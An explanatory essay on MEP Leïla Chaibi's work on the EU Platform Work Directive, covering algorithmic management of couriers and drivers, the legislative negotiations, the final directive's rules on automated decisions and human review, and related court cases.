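# Leïla Chaibi on algorithmic management and the EU Platform Work Directive

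## The directive and Chaibi's part in it

Leïla Chaibi is a French politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 for the left-wing party La France insoumise. In her first term she worked mainly on the EU directive on platform work. It covers people who get paid work through an app or website, such as Uber drivers and Deliveroo couriers, and the companies that run these services, which the directive calls digital labour platforms. The directive makes it easier for these workers to obtain employee status, and it limits algorithmic management, the use of software to do what managers do. Chaibi negotiated the text for The Left, her party's group in the Parliament.

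### How an app manages a courier

A courier who delivers restaurant meals may never meet a manager. The app chooses which courier to offer an order, calculates the route and expected time, and sets the pay for the trip. It also records how fast the courier responds and may combine this with customers' ratings into a score. Couriers with poor scores may get fewer orders, and the platform can suspend or close their accounts, known as deactivation, which interrupts or ends their work.

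In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report to the French National Assembly, Simonnet (2024) described much the same routine and blamed accidents on the pressure it creates. Danielle Simonnet belonged to Chaibi's party, and her report argues for the directive as well as describing the trade. She cited the sociologist Sophie Bernard's finding that couriers and drivers must work twelve to fourteen hours a day for a decent income, with most trips paying under five euros and no pay for waiting at restaurants.

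In Social Europe's *‘Gig’ workers in Europe*, the labour-law scholars Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano explain the directive's terms for such software. Automated monitoring systems track or evaluate people's work, while automated decision-making systems make or support decisions about them, such as those on tasks, earnings or account suspension. A single app can do both, for example by recording late deliveries and using that record in a decision to deactivate an account.

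Just before their final vote, members of Parliament heard the case of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider for the delivery company Glovo who died in an accident at work in Florence in 2022. Brave New Europe's *Big majority in European Parliament vote for Platform Work Directive agreement* recounts that Glovo "robo-fired" him after his death for not completing the delivery.

This kind of software is also relevant to whether a courier is really self-employed. French courts look for subordination, meaning that one party can direct, control and sanction the other's work. In March 2020 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and labour cases, found subordination between Uber and a driver. According to Simonnet, the court's reasons included that the driver could not set fares or choose the route, and that Uber had disconnected the driver's account. Uber exercises this control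 largely through its app, so how the app worked was evidence that the driver had an employer.

### Chaibi before and in Parliament

Chaibi grew up in Toulouse, studied at its Institute of Political Studies, and spent 18 years as an activist before her election. She campaigned for interns' rights and for housing, and helped occupy supermarkets as well as empty buildings in Paris. In an early 2021 interview with Brave New Europe, a website that follows gig work, she connected these causes by saying that renting a flat in France takes a standard job, and that standard jobs have become hard to find. She argued that companies keep inventing non-standard jobs to escape labour law and social contributions, with internships an earlier example and platforms the latest.

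In Parliament she joined the committee on employment and social affairs and later became a vice-chair. Her party's members elected her head of their delegation on 22 June 2022, according to La France insoumise's *Leïla Chaibi désignée présidente de la délégation France insoumise au Parlement européen* (2022). She influenced the directive through a less visible post, as shadow rapporteur. Parliament assigns each bill to one member, the rapporteur, and every other political group names a shadow to negotiate the wording on its behalf. Parltrack's *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*, a public log of the procedure, lists Chaibi as shadow both in the employment committee and for the transport committee's opinion.

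Chaibi also co-organised a forum in Parliament in Brussels on 12 December 2019, which brought together dozens of couriers and drivers from across Europe. A second forum in 2021 drew more than 100 workers from 18 countries. She called this a "popular lobby" to counter the companies' lobbying. She gave her fullest account of it under oath on 30 March 2023, before the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), a French inquiry into leaked documents about Uber's lobbying. She testified that the pressure on officials changed direction once they noticed that workers as well as lobbyists were watching them. This is a participant's judgement and is hard to test. The inquiry's chair, Benjamin Haddad, who belonged to President Macron's party and disputed several of her other points, agreed that the platforms' lobbying of Parliament had failed.

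### How the EU makes a directive

The European Parliament cannot introduce a bill. The EU treaties reserve that power, with few exceptions, to the European Commission, the Union's executive. The usual justification is that the Commission must act in the general interest of the Union and so can draft laws with all member states in view. Parliament may adopt an "own-initiative report" recommending what a future proposal should contain. A majority of its members may also formally request a proposal, and the Commission must explain its reasons if it declines.

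After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, each settle their own version. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve it. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve by passing their own laws, a step called transposition. The EU had little choice but to use a directive, because the treaty article on working conditions allows it to set minimum requirements only in that form.

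The Council's voting rules decided much of what followed. A text needs the support of at least 15 states that together hold 65 per cent of the EU's population, and an abstention counts in practice as a vote against. France and Germany hold about a third of the population, so they need little help to keep support below 65 per cent. But the treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four states, so a group of exactly four can no longer block a text if one of them leaves.

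### From Chaibi's draft to the vote of April 2024

In 2019, before taking office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to look at ways of improving platform workers' conditions, but she didn't say whether she would propose a law or what kind. Chaibi feared a text that suited the companies. In November 2020 she published a complete bill of her own, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on digital platform workers* (2020), which included an article on algorithms, and handed it to Nicolas Schmit, the commissioner for employment. "This is an unusual approach within the EU institutions," she said in The Left's *Proposed directive offers rights recognition for digital platform workers*. The bill had no legal force, and she told Brave New Europe that the best outcome would be for the Commission to copy and paste it.

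Parliament adopted its own-initiative report on 16 September 2021 by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions (European Parliament, *Conditions de travail, droits et protection sociale justes pour les travailleurs*, 2021). The report called for a presumption of employment, a rule that treats a platform worker as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rapporteur, Sylvie Brunet, came from Macron's electoral list, although the French government opposed such a rule. Chaibi testified that the presumption was missing from Brunet's first version and was added during negotiations between the political groups. She said that four days after the vote, France's ambassador to the EU told her the Commission was very unlikely to follow Parliament. However, the Commission proposed a presumption on 9 December 2021.

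The employment committee agreed a stronger version on 12 December 2022. Opponents forced a vote of the full Parliament, which confirmed the committee's text as its negotiating mandate on 2 February 2023 by 376 votes to 212, with 15 abstentions. The left could not have passed it alone. Chaibi credited part of the traditional right, whose negotiator, Dennis Radtke, was a former trade unionist. She also credited an argument more typical of the right, that companies paying social contributions should not have to compete with companies that avoid them.

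Governments took longer to agree. In December 2022 seven states blocked a compromise from the Czech government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. Chaibi considered the text an empty shell, and told Piero Valmassoi, an activist at a couriers' centre in Brussels, that her side's strategy was to stall until Spain took over the presidency in July 2023. The Council agreed its position slightly earlier, on 12 June, but Spain led the talks with Parliament.

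Those talks produced a deal on 13 December 2023. "I would have liked this agreement to be more ambitious," Chaibi said (in French) in La France insoumise's *Uber n’a pas fait sa loi en Europe !* (2023), adding that Uber did not get to write the law. Nine days later the member states' ambassadors failed to approve it. Negotiators reached a second, weaker deal on 8 February 2024, and the ambassadors turned that down too. France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support, and blocking a deal takes at least four states. In early March, Chaibi said in Cross-Border Talks' *Leila Chaibi* that her side needed to win over only one of them, and she had hopes of Estonia. SOLIDAR's *The EU finally sees platform workers* reports that both Greece and Estonia changed position when labour ministers met on 11 March, and the deal went through.

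Parliament approved the directive on 24 April 2024 by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions. The Council formally adopted it that October, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it.

### Two halves and one argument

Most of the fighting was over when the presumption of employment should apply. The answer changed with each text:

| Text | When the presumption applies |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2021 | The relationship meets two of five criteria |
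| Parliament's mandate, February 2023 | Always, unless the platform disproves it |
| Council position, June 2023 | The relationship meets three of seven criteria |
| First deal, December 2023 | The relationship meets two of five indicators |
| Final text, 2024 | Facts indicate control and direction, under national law and practice |

The Commission's criteria included a platform's power to set pay and its supervision of work by electronic means. Haddad defended criteria as a common guide for judges across Europe, without which each country would go its own way. Chaibi replied that platforms could design around them. The head of Heetch, a French ride-hailing company, had told her that a platform could escape the criterion on pay by setting only a maximum price. She also worried that platforms would do the checking themselves and always find the criteria unmet, so workers would have to go to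 court to prove otherwise. The final text has no list of criteria, which makes it harder to evade, but it leaves the details to national law, which is close to the outcome Haddad warned of.

The Commission estimated that 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and that up to 5.5 million of them might have the wrong employment status. It expected its proposal to turn between 1.72 and 4.1 million people into employees. After the final vote, Chaibi spoke of more than 5 million workers gaining access to labour law. Her figure is roughly the number who might have the wrong status, and well above the number the Commission expected even its own proposal to reclassify.

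The chapter on algorithmic management drew far less attention. Simonnet reports that by December 2022 most national delegations already supported it, while they remained deeply divided over employment status. Aloisi and De Stefano called it both "uncontroversial" and the directive's most promising chapter. But Parliament wanted to bar automated systems from taking any important decision alone, while the Council wanted to limit the stricter checks to certain decisions, such as suspending an account. The chapter also covers more people than the presumption, because it protects the genuinely self-employed.

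Chaibi's reactions to the votes of 2021, 2023 and 2024 are about employment status, and so is nearly all of her testimony in Paris. When she brought up algorithms, she was often making a point about status. In La France insoumise's *Leïla Chaibi, engagée depuis deux ans pour la protection des travailleurs* (2021), for example, she asked what independence a person has when entirely subject to an algorithm. The companies also focused on status. Uber responded to the final vote by saying that the directive kept "the status quo", since each country and court would go on deciding who is an employee.

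### The existing rule on automated decisions

Platform workers already had some protection against decisions by software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and covers both employees and the self-employed. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

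A company may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its protection for a courier whose account has been closed depends largely on whether a person was involved. If software alone closed the account, the article applies, though the platform may still argue that automation was necessary to run the contract. If an employee approved the closure, the platform can say that a human decided. Data protection authorities do not accept perfunctory approval as human involvement, but the courier has to find out how the company made the decision. Smaller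 decisions are even harder to challenge, because losing one order hardly counts as a significant effect, even if a thousand such decisions add up to a month's income.

According to Parltrack's summary of its 2022 report, Parliament's employment committee considered algorithmic management already unlawful in the EU when it significantly affects people and involves no input from human managers. That is too strong, because Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions. One of these is consent, a doubtful basis because a courier who needs the work can hardly refuse. The law firm Linklaters, in *The Platform Work Directive* (2024), called the validity of consent in employment a "vexed question" under the GDPR. Aloisi and De Stefano also criticised the lack of a strong collective dimension. Article 22 lets an individual courier contest a deactivation, but it gives a union no right to negotiate over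 the system that produced it.

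## Chaibi's argument for regulating platform algorithms

Chaibi wanted platform workers to have a right to negotiate over the software that manages them, which the GDPR does not give them. She argued more from labour law than from privacy law.

### From control to negotiation

In her testimony in Paris in March 2023, which the Assemblée nationale transcribed, Chaibi started from the legal test of subordination. She argued that anyone who can direct, control and sanction a person's work must in return apply labour law and pay social contributions.

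In Chaibi's view, platforms exercise all three powers through the app. They direct couriers by assigning orders and setting pay, control them by tracking and rating them, and punish them by withholding orders or closing their accounts. In her November 2020 article for Social Europe, *A proposal to legislate for the rights of platform workers*, Chaibi wrote that workers and unions had raised the role of algorithms in controlling labour as a major concern. She blamed this control for exploitation and harm to workers' well-being.

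Her group later made the same argument in its proposed changes to the directive. According to one filed under the name of José Gusmão, a Portuguese member of The Left, an algorithm that distributes work, sets rates or punishes workers "merely reproduces the framework and role of the employer in the digital realm" (Parltrack, *136 Amendments of José GUSMÃO related to 2021/0414(COD)*).

If the app does a manager's job, its settings are in effect the rules of the workplace. Employees can usually find out what rules they work under, and their unions can bargain over them. A courier who stops getting orders for no apparent reason can do neither. Chaibi therefore wanted platforms to explain their algorithms and negotiate over changes to them.

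This argument would apply even if the software were unbiased and perfectly accurate, because the platform would still be using an employer's powers. But it does depend on platforms having those powers, and Chaibi sometimes overstated the evidence that they do. She told Brave New Europe in early 2021 that "all the judges agree" on this. In Paris she said more cautiously that judges generally reclassified the workers who sued, and the Commission noted "diverse outcomes" in national courts in its proposal.

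### What the 2020 draft required

Chaibi's draft directive has eleven articles, three of which deal with algorithms or data. Article 2 defines a worker as anyone who contracts with a digital platform to supply labour for a service the platform organises, rather than creating a presumption of employment that a platform could disprove.

Article 3(f) covers the functioning of algorithms, the processing of personal data and the right to disconnect, which lets workers ignore work messages outside working hours. Platforms would have to set out terms on all three in contracts, arbitration awards or collective agreements that are "universally applicable". Such an agreement binds every company in a sector, including those that refused to sign it, so a platform that accepted limits on its algorithm would not have to compete with rivals operating without them.

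Under Article 4, platforms would have to make their algorithms intelligible to workers and their representatives. They would also have to publish the main parameters that determine:

- how they allocate teams, job offers and places of work
- how they assess work
- how they treat waiting time
- how they calculate pay

The description would have to be in plain language, show how much each parameter counts and stay up to date. A delivery platform might have to reveal, for example, that accepting orders quickly counts for more than customer ratings. It would not have to publish its code or explain to a particular courier why an order went to someone else. Article 4 also applies EU anti-discrimination law to algorithms.

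Article 5 confirms that the GDPR applies and adds a collective right. Platforms would have to bargain with workers' representatives over any data processing meant to rate workers, and over "any planned changes to an algorithm". Taken literally, that covers even minor technical fixes, and a platform may change its software every week. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail, so workers might bargain over a change without being able to stop it.

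The draft has no explicit ban on automated dismissal, no right to human review and no rule on data about workers' emotions. Chaibi didn't explain these omissions. She may have thought other laws would deal with some of them, since the GDPR already gave people a limited right to human intervention, and workers with employee status would be covered by national rules on dismissal.

### Dismissal, human review and emotional data

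The Commission took up two of these three subjects before Chaibi's group did. Its December 2021 proposal let workers ask for a review of automated decisions and barred platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The Left's amendments followed on 10 June 2022 and were among 860 that members tabled in the employment committee.

| Subject | Chaibi's draft, 2020 | Commission proposal, 2021 | The Left's amendments, 2022 |
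|---|---|---|---|
| Automated dismissal | No specific rule | Written reasons for closing an account, and a right to ask for a review | No use of automatically collected data to suspend or end the employment relationship |
| Human review | No such right | Workers may request a review of significant decisions | Unions may request one too |
| Emotional data | No rule | Platforms may not process it | Platforms may not access or collect it either |

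The amendment on dismissal would ban dismissal by software and also stop human managers from relying on the app's records, even to dismiss a courier who kept the food. It is in tension with another amendment on the same list, which calls for human intervention or oversight in dismissals and so implies that automated systems will still play some part in them. The group may have meant the second amendment as a fallback, since members often propose amendments that they expect to bargain away.

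The amendments are much more demanding on collective rights than the 2020 draft. Workers' representatives would have a "power of co-decision" over algorithmic systems, and a platform would need approval from a union or the labour inspectorate before introducing one. Platforms would also have to drop any part of a work-management algorithm that they could not explain to workers and unions. That could rule out some machine-learning systems, because their owners may know the input data and the resulting decision but be unable to explain why the system made it.

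Chaibi very probably co-signed these amendments and may have drafted some, but it isn't certain how many of the demands were her own. She was the group's negotiator, and her Parltrack profile lists 167 amendments by her to this directive and names Gusmão as co-author of 632 of her amendments on all subjects. The text also has traces of French, though the group had other French speakers. "Wage portage" is a literal translation of *portage salarial*, a French form of employment through an intermediary, and a footnote links to a French-language page of the International Labour Organization.

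In public she concentrated on other things:

- **September 2021.** After Parliament's vote on its own-initiative report, she welcomed the presumption of employment and the rejection of a "third status" between employee and self-employed. Her statement is in La France insoumise's *Un rapport voté au Parlement européen qui met Uber et Deliveroo en plate forme* (2021).
- **September 2022.** Three months after the amendments, she said most of the battle was over the presumption, its criteria and sparing workers from having to go to court, as reported by Paulic, in *Digital platform workers, The Left Group in European Parliament wants to counter undermining of platforms*.
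- **February 2023.** Before the vote on Parliament's mandate, The Left (2023) quoted her as saying that members would decide whether the directive was "pro-worker or pro-lobby". Her press release afterwards, La France insoumise's *Travailleurs de plateforme*, presented employee status as the route to workers' rights.
- **July 2023.** As talks with the Council began, Chaibi (2023), in *Directive travailleurs de plateformes*, listed social protection, the minimum wage, paid leave and pensions among the things workers stood to gain.

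Chaibi does not mention automated dismissal, human review or emotional data in any of these statements, and algorithms did not come up in her hour of testimony in Paris. Parltrack's *58 Plenary speeches of Leila CHAIBI* includes contributions to debates on Uber's lobbying and on the Council's deadlock over the directive. None of the titles refers to algorithms, but most are titles of whole debates, so they are poor evidence of what she said.

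Her priorities make sense if employee status brings most other protections with it. But they mean the detailed case for these three safeguards is in the amendments, for which she shares responsibility with her group.

### Uber's alternative and the French government's

On 15 February 2021 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published a white paper called "A Better Deal". Chaibi told the Paris inquiry that the paper opposed any change to platform workers' independent status, including making them employees, but proposed to give them more rights, especially through social dialogue (talks between platforms and workers' representatives).

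The French government favoured a similar approach and set up an authority, the ARPE, to organise such talks. These produced an agreement on minimum fares for drivers around the time of Parliament's vote in February 2023, and Uber publicised it when members voted.

There is a reasonable case for negotiated rights, which can reach workers without years of litigation. Talks could cover algorithms as well as fares. Someone who drives for a few hours a week alongside another job may care more about a decent fare, or getting a blocked account reopened, than about an employment contract.

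Chaibi replied that the deal was better only for the employer. Drivers could not set their prices or work as they wished, so they had all the constraints of employees without the advantages of self-employment. She said platforms were using social dialogue to avoid their obligations as employers, and in a February 2023 press release she called such dialogues a sham. She gave a more specific reason to distrust them in her 2020 draft, where she wrote that workers without employment contracts may face "insurmountable difficulties" in organising, bargaining and taking collective action. If so, a platform has little reason to concede much in talks, especially over the software it uses to run the business.

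Chaibi did not object to self-employment itself. She cited Doctolib, a medical booking service, as a platform whose workers were genuinely independent, and contrasted it with platforms that set their workers' prices.

Chaibi also testified that France was the only European country to follow the position Khosrowshahi had set out in the white paper "A Better Deal". Her own account makes it doubtful that the paper was the source of French policy, though the two positions were close. A 2019 French law would have let platforms sign charters that stopped workers from asking a court for employee status, but the Constitutional Council struck that part out. Soon afterwards, more than a year before "A Better Deal", lobbyists for Uber and Deliveroo told her that Macron's approach was their model for Europe.

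Her larger fear was that other employers would copy the platforms. If delivery companies could direct workers without employing them, she told the inquiry, many businesses might replace employees with people who were self-employed only on paper. She offered little evidence for this prediction beyond the history of non-standard jobs.

Chaibi relied on the delivery company Just Eat to support her claim that platforms could afford to employ people. In early 2021 she pointed to its plan to hire 4,500 people in France. By March 2023 it was cutting jobs there, though she said it led its market in Spain. The French cuts weaken her example, but she would also expect them if a company that employs its couriers has to compete with others that don't.

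The argument over status has continued in France. In July 2026, a little over four months before the EU's deadline, the deputies Simonnet, Hervieu and colleagues put forward *Proposition de loi visant à transposer la directive européenne* (2026), a bill to transpose the directive.

### Whether some members relayed Uber's interests

Chaibi also told the inquiry that some members of the European Parliament had acted as "relays" for the platforms. Haddad, the chair, asked whether she had concrete evidence that lobbying explained their positions, since members might disagree about the presumption of employment for ideological, economic or political reasons.

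Chaibi partly conceded the point, saying that ideology was probably the main factor and that she wasn't claiming Uber paid Macron or the members concerned. She said some people sincerely believed that labour law was too rigid and that weaker protection would help the job market.

Chaibi gave the example of members of Parliament who had never spoken on the subject before but invited colleagues to events about the directive. She said no workers were invited, and the events relied on two studies, one by Accenture, funded by Uber, and one by Copenhagen Economics, funded by an association of platforms. She also named Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish member who had called a drivers' representative an ignorant activist. Skyttedal had collected the signatures that forced the full Parliament to vote on the committee's text.

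The industry also commissioned legal arguments. *Legal assessment of the European Parliament's amendments to the Platform Work Directive* (2023) is a memo from the law firm Gide to the association Delivery Platforms Europe, with the slogan "Grasp all, Lose all". A Lithuanian business organisation then enclosed the memo with its own letter about the directive.

This evidence shows that companies supplied members with arguments and that some members promoted them, but not that lobbying changed anyone's mind. A member who already agreed with Uber would also have been glad to host its events. Chaibi had outside help too, and thanks a couriers' representative and a European trade union official by name in her draft, but that doesn't suggest her opinions were not her own. Her complaint is stronger when it concerns access, because the companies could afford studies and a permanent presence in Brussels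 and the couriers could not.

### Whether algorithm rules need employment status

Chaibi's draft gave rights over algorithms only to people it defined as workers. But according to Parltrack's log of the directive, the Commission's proposal gave both employees and the genuinely self-employed the new rights to transparency and review.

The directive's two legal bases, which the Council of the EU (2023) set out when preparing its position, help to explain which rights can extend to self-employed people. Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows rules on the working conditions of workers. Article 16 allows rules on personal data, which can protect everyone who works through a platform. A self-employed courier can therefore have a right to know how an algorithm uses personal data, or to have an account closure explained, without first proving subordination to the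 platform.

Transparency, the subject of Article 4 of Chaibi's draft, is easy to extend to everyone regardless of employment status, but the bargaining in Article 5 fits employees better. EU competition law generally treats self-employed people as businesses, so an agreement among them on prices can count as a cartel. The Commission issued guidelines in September 2022 that exempt many collective agreements by people who work alone through platforms, but employees had never needed an exemption.

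By 2022 her group had moved towards wider coverage. Its amendments applied the rules on transparency and human oversight to the genuinely self-employed, and even gave them protection against dismissal, modelled on EU law for commercial agents. But another amendment described people subject to automated monitoring and decision-making as "therefore salaried workers" unless someone proved otherwise. That inference is too broad by Chaibi's own test, under which an algorithm is evidence of employment only if the platform uses it to direct, control and sanction work. Doctolib also runs on software, and she considered the people who use it to find clients clearly independent.

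Rules on algorithms can still help workers to obtain employee status. The Commission wanted platforms to carry the burden of proof partly because they know how their algorithms work. If a platform has to publish how it allocates orders, a courier may be able to show a court that refusing an order reduces the chance of getting another. That would be evidence that the platform sanctions couriers for refusing work, and therefore that it is their employer.

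## What the law gives, compared with what Chaibi asked for

Chaibi's 2020 draft dealt with algorithms and data in three articles. The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), has nine (Articles 7 to 15, which make up Chapter III). These are more detailed than hers and in some respects stricter, but they do not give workers the right she wanted most, to bargain over the software.

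### Banned uses of data

Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data on private conversations, including those with other workers or with union representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as collective bargaining
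- infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation
- identify someone by searching a database of many people's biometric data

An app may therefore track a courier's location during a shift but not after the courier logs off. The bans apply from the start of recruitment. They cover any automated system that affects people "in any manner", so a platform can't avoid them by arguing that its software makes only minor decisions.

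The directive bans biometric identification, but according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), platforms may still compare a selfie with an earlier photo of the same person if other data law allows it. A courier can therefore still lose access because software fails to recognise their face.

The recitals also state that platforms should not rely on workers' consent to process their data. This closes much of the gap the GDPR left. But a recital only guides courts in interpreting the articles and does not bind platforms by itself.

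### Disclosure

Under Article 8, platforms must always carry out a data-protection impact assessment, the written study that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. They must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the result.

Article 9 requires platforms to disclose which automated systems they use, what those systems monitor, and which decisions they make or support. For decision-making systems, platforms must give the main parameters and their relative importance, explain how a person's data or behaviour affects the outcome, and list the grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. Workers receive a short version of this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for the full version, which their representatives receive automatically. People can also take their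 ratings to another platform, which makes it easier for an experienced courier to leave.

### Human decisions and human review

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their systems and, at least every two years, evaluate how automated decisions affect people. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluation. The staff responsible must have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or switching it off.

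The most important rule for an individual worker is Article 10(5), under which only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

Article 11 lets people ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons without being asked. The worker can then request a review.

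Suppose Italian law follows the directive's wording, and a ride-hailing platform's software flags a driver in Milan for fraud on 1 March 2027 because several trips look fake. The software is not allowed to freeze the account while staff investigate, because even a temporary suspension needs a human decision. An employee looks at the case on 2 March and closes the account the same day.

| Step | Deadline | In this example |
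|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The day the decision takes effect | 2 March |
| Driver requests a review | None in the directive | 12 March |
| Written reply to the request | Two weeks after the platform receives it | 26 March |
| Correction, if the decision infringed the driver's rights | Two weeks after the decision | 16 March |

The last two deadlines are inconsistent, because the platform must correct an unlawful decision by 16 March but need not answer the driver until 26 March. A driver who takes three weeks to complain does so after the correction deadline has passed. The cause is probably poor drafting, and national laws could fix the problem by counting both periods from the request.

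If the platform cannot undo the decision, it must pay compensation. Article 18 separately requires access to redress for breaches of the directive, which should let a reinstated driver claim lost income. The driver can also go to court, where a judge may order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information about the fraud system.

However, Article 11 requires correction only if the decision infringed the driver's rights. The recitals mention labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection. If the app recorded trips wrongly, the driver can argue that the platform breached the GDPR's requirement that data be accurate. If the records were right and the employee was merely harsh, the driver may get only a reasoned reply, unless national dismissal law offers more.

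Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern personal data. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling, which is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### Rules that depend on employment status

Articles 7 to 11 protect employees and the self-employed alike, except that the right to explanation and review in Article 11 does not apply to "business users", traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. An EU regulation of 2019 gives them separate rights to be given reasons and to complain. Someone who sells repairs to households through a task marketplace could be a business user. A self-employed Uber driver probably would not be, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service rather than just online intermediation. Article 10(5) applies even to business users, so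 a human must still make any decision to close their accounts.

Articles 12 and 13 cover only people with employee status. Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and forbids using them in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. This could apply to delivery times that a courier can meet only by running red lights, but the directive would not protect a self-employed courier given the same times.

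Article 13 requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the cost. If the workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly. Where national law provides for representatives of self-employed people, those representatives can obtain information and request reviews on their behalf, but have no right to be consulted.

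Chaibi's focus on employment status has a practical justification. The directive helps couriers get a say before the platform changes its software, but only if the law recognises them as employees.

### The directive beside Chaibi's draft

| Subject | Chaibi's draft, 2020 | Directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Collective terms on ending contracts, but no rule on who decides | A human must decide |
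| Use of personal data | The GDPR, plus bargaining over ratings | The GDPR, plus the bans in Article 7 |
| How the algorithm works | Main parameters and their weight, made public | Main parameters and their weight, given to workers, representatives and authorities |
| Challenging a decision | No procedure | Explanation, review and correction |
| Rating systems | Collective bargaining | Disclosure, and consultation before substantial changes |
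| Changes to the algorithm | Bargaining over any planned change | Consultation on substantial changes |
| Health and safety | Collective terms, with no specific rule on software | Risk assessment and a ban on undue pressure |

The directive does much more than Chaibi's draft for an individual in dispute with a platform. In the draft, Chaibi called work requests generated by algorithms "a source of arbitrariness on a daily basis", but a courier who lost an account would have had to rely on the GDPR and whatever the unions had negotiated. The directive gives that courier a human decision, written reasons and a deadline for the platform's reply.

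The directive also covers more kinds of work than Chaibi's draft, which defined platforms as service companies that supply a workforce, in particular for passenger transport and meal delivery. The directive includes work done entirely online, such as translation. But her draft gave all its rights to everyone who worked for the platforms it covered, with no separate class of self-employed people who could not bargain.

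The directive gives workers much less collective power than Chaibi's draft would have. EU law defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue. For major changes to the organisation of work, the 2002 directive on consultation requires employers to consult with a view to reaching an agreement, but the platform can still go ahead if the two sides disagree. National law may also exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees or, if it counts by workplace, workplaces with fewer than 20. A platform that treats its couriers as self-employed may have few enough employees to qualify for the exemption.

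The practical difference between bargaining and consultation is smaller than it seems, because Chaibi's draft also had no rule for failed talks. But bargaining aims at a binding agreement, and under her draft such agreements would have covered every company in the sector. If a union is only consulted, the platform can introduce a new rating system despite the union's objections. Her draft also covered "any planned changes", while the directive covers only substantial ones.

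The directive leaves room for her approach. Article 25 requires governments to encourage collective bargaining in platform work, including on workers' rights over algorithms, and governments may pass laws more favourable to workers. Under Article 28, they may also allow collective agreements that depart from the rules on safety and consultation, provided that workers' overall protection remains intact. A strong union could negotiate a veto under these provisions, though a weak one might accept less than the directive offers.

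The final text also lacks the "power of co-decision" and the ban on using automatically collected data to dismiss people that The Left proposed in its 2022 amendments. A platform employee may close an account based on the app's records alone.

### Whether human review can work

When drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, the company already claimed to have people checking its decisions. A British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported the cases, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in three judgments on 4 April 2023. Two concerned Uber and one concerned Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. British drivers could sue in Amsterdam under the GDPR because both companies ran their European business through Dutch subsidiaries.

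One of the Uber cases closely resembles the Milan example. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that a specialist team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court held that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before the decision to close their accounts.

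In the other two judgments, the court ordered the companies to explain more of their software. Uber had to explain automated decisions on matters such as pricing and trip allocation, and Ola had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers. Both companies argued that they were protecting trade secrets, but the court found that this did not justify leaving drivers without an explanation.

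These rulings show that judges can tell whether a person made a decision or merely signed off on it, if they look at who decided and what that person knew. But the remedy is slow, and people who drive for a living cannot wait three years for an explanation. The drivers in the fraud case sued in 2020 and won on appeal in 2023. That October, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly.

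The directive should shorten such disputes, because the driver can now obtain reasons without first proving that software alone made the decision. But Article 10(5) does not define a human decision. Article 10 requires the staff who oversee the systems to have competence, training and authority, and Article 11 requires the same of the contact person, while the person who closes the account need only be "a human being". National courts could fill this gap by asking the questions the Amsterdam court asked, although a Dutch ruling on the GDPR does not bind judges in other countries.

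Before the text was final, the legal scholars Michael Veale, Michael Silberman and Reuben Binns argued in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive* (2023) that the Commission's rules were well drafted overall but needed a stronger standard for reviewers to apply. Without one, a reviewer may check only whether the software followed the platform's own policy, even if the driver's complaint is that the policy is unfair. The final text did not settle this. Veale, Silberman and Binns also addressed national governments, which can still write a standard into their own laws.

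A more basic objection is that people are poor at checking software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people generally cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. Platforms also have an incentive to keep reviews short, since they pay for the reviewer's time.

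The directive backs up the human reviewer with other safeguards. A reviewer who must give written reasons, and whose employer may have to disclose the evidence in court, has an incentive to read the file. The evaluation every two years can also uncover errors that no individual case would reveal, such as a fraud system that flags one group of drivers far more often than others. These safeguards are worth having, but a platform could still meet many of its duties with template letters, and workers' representatives would have to notice.

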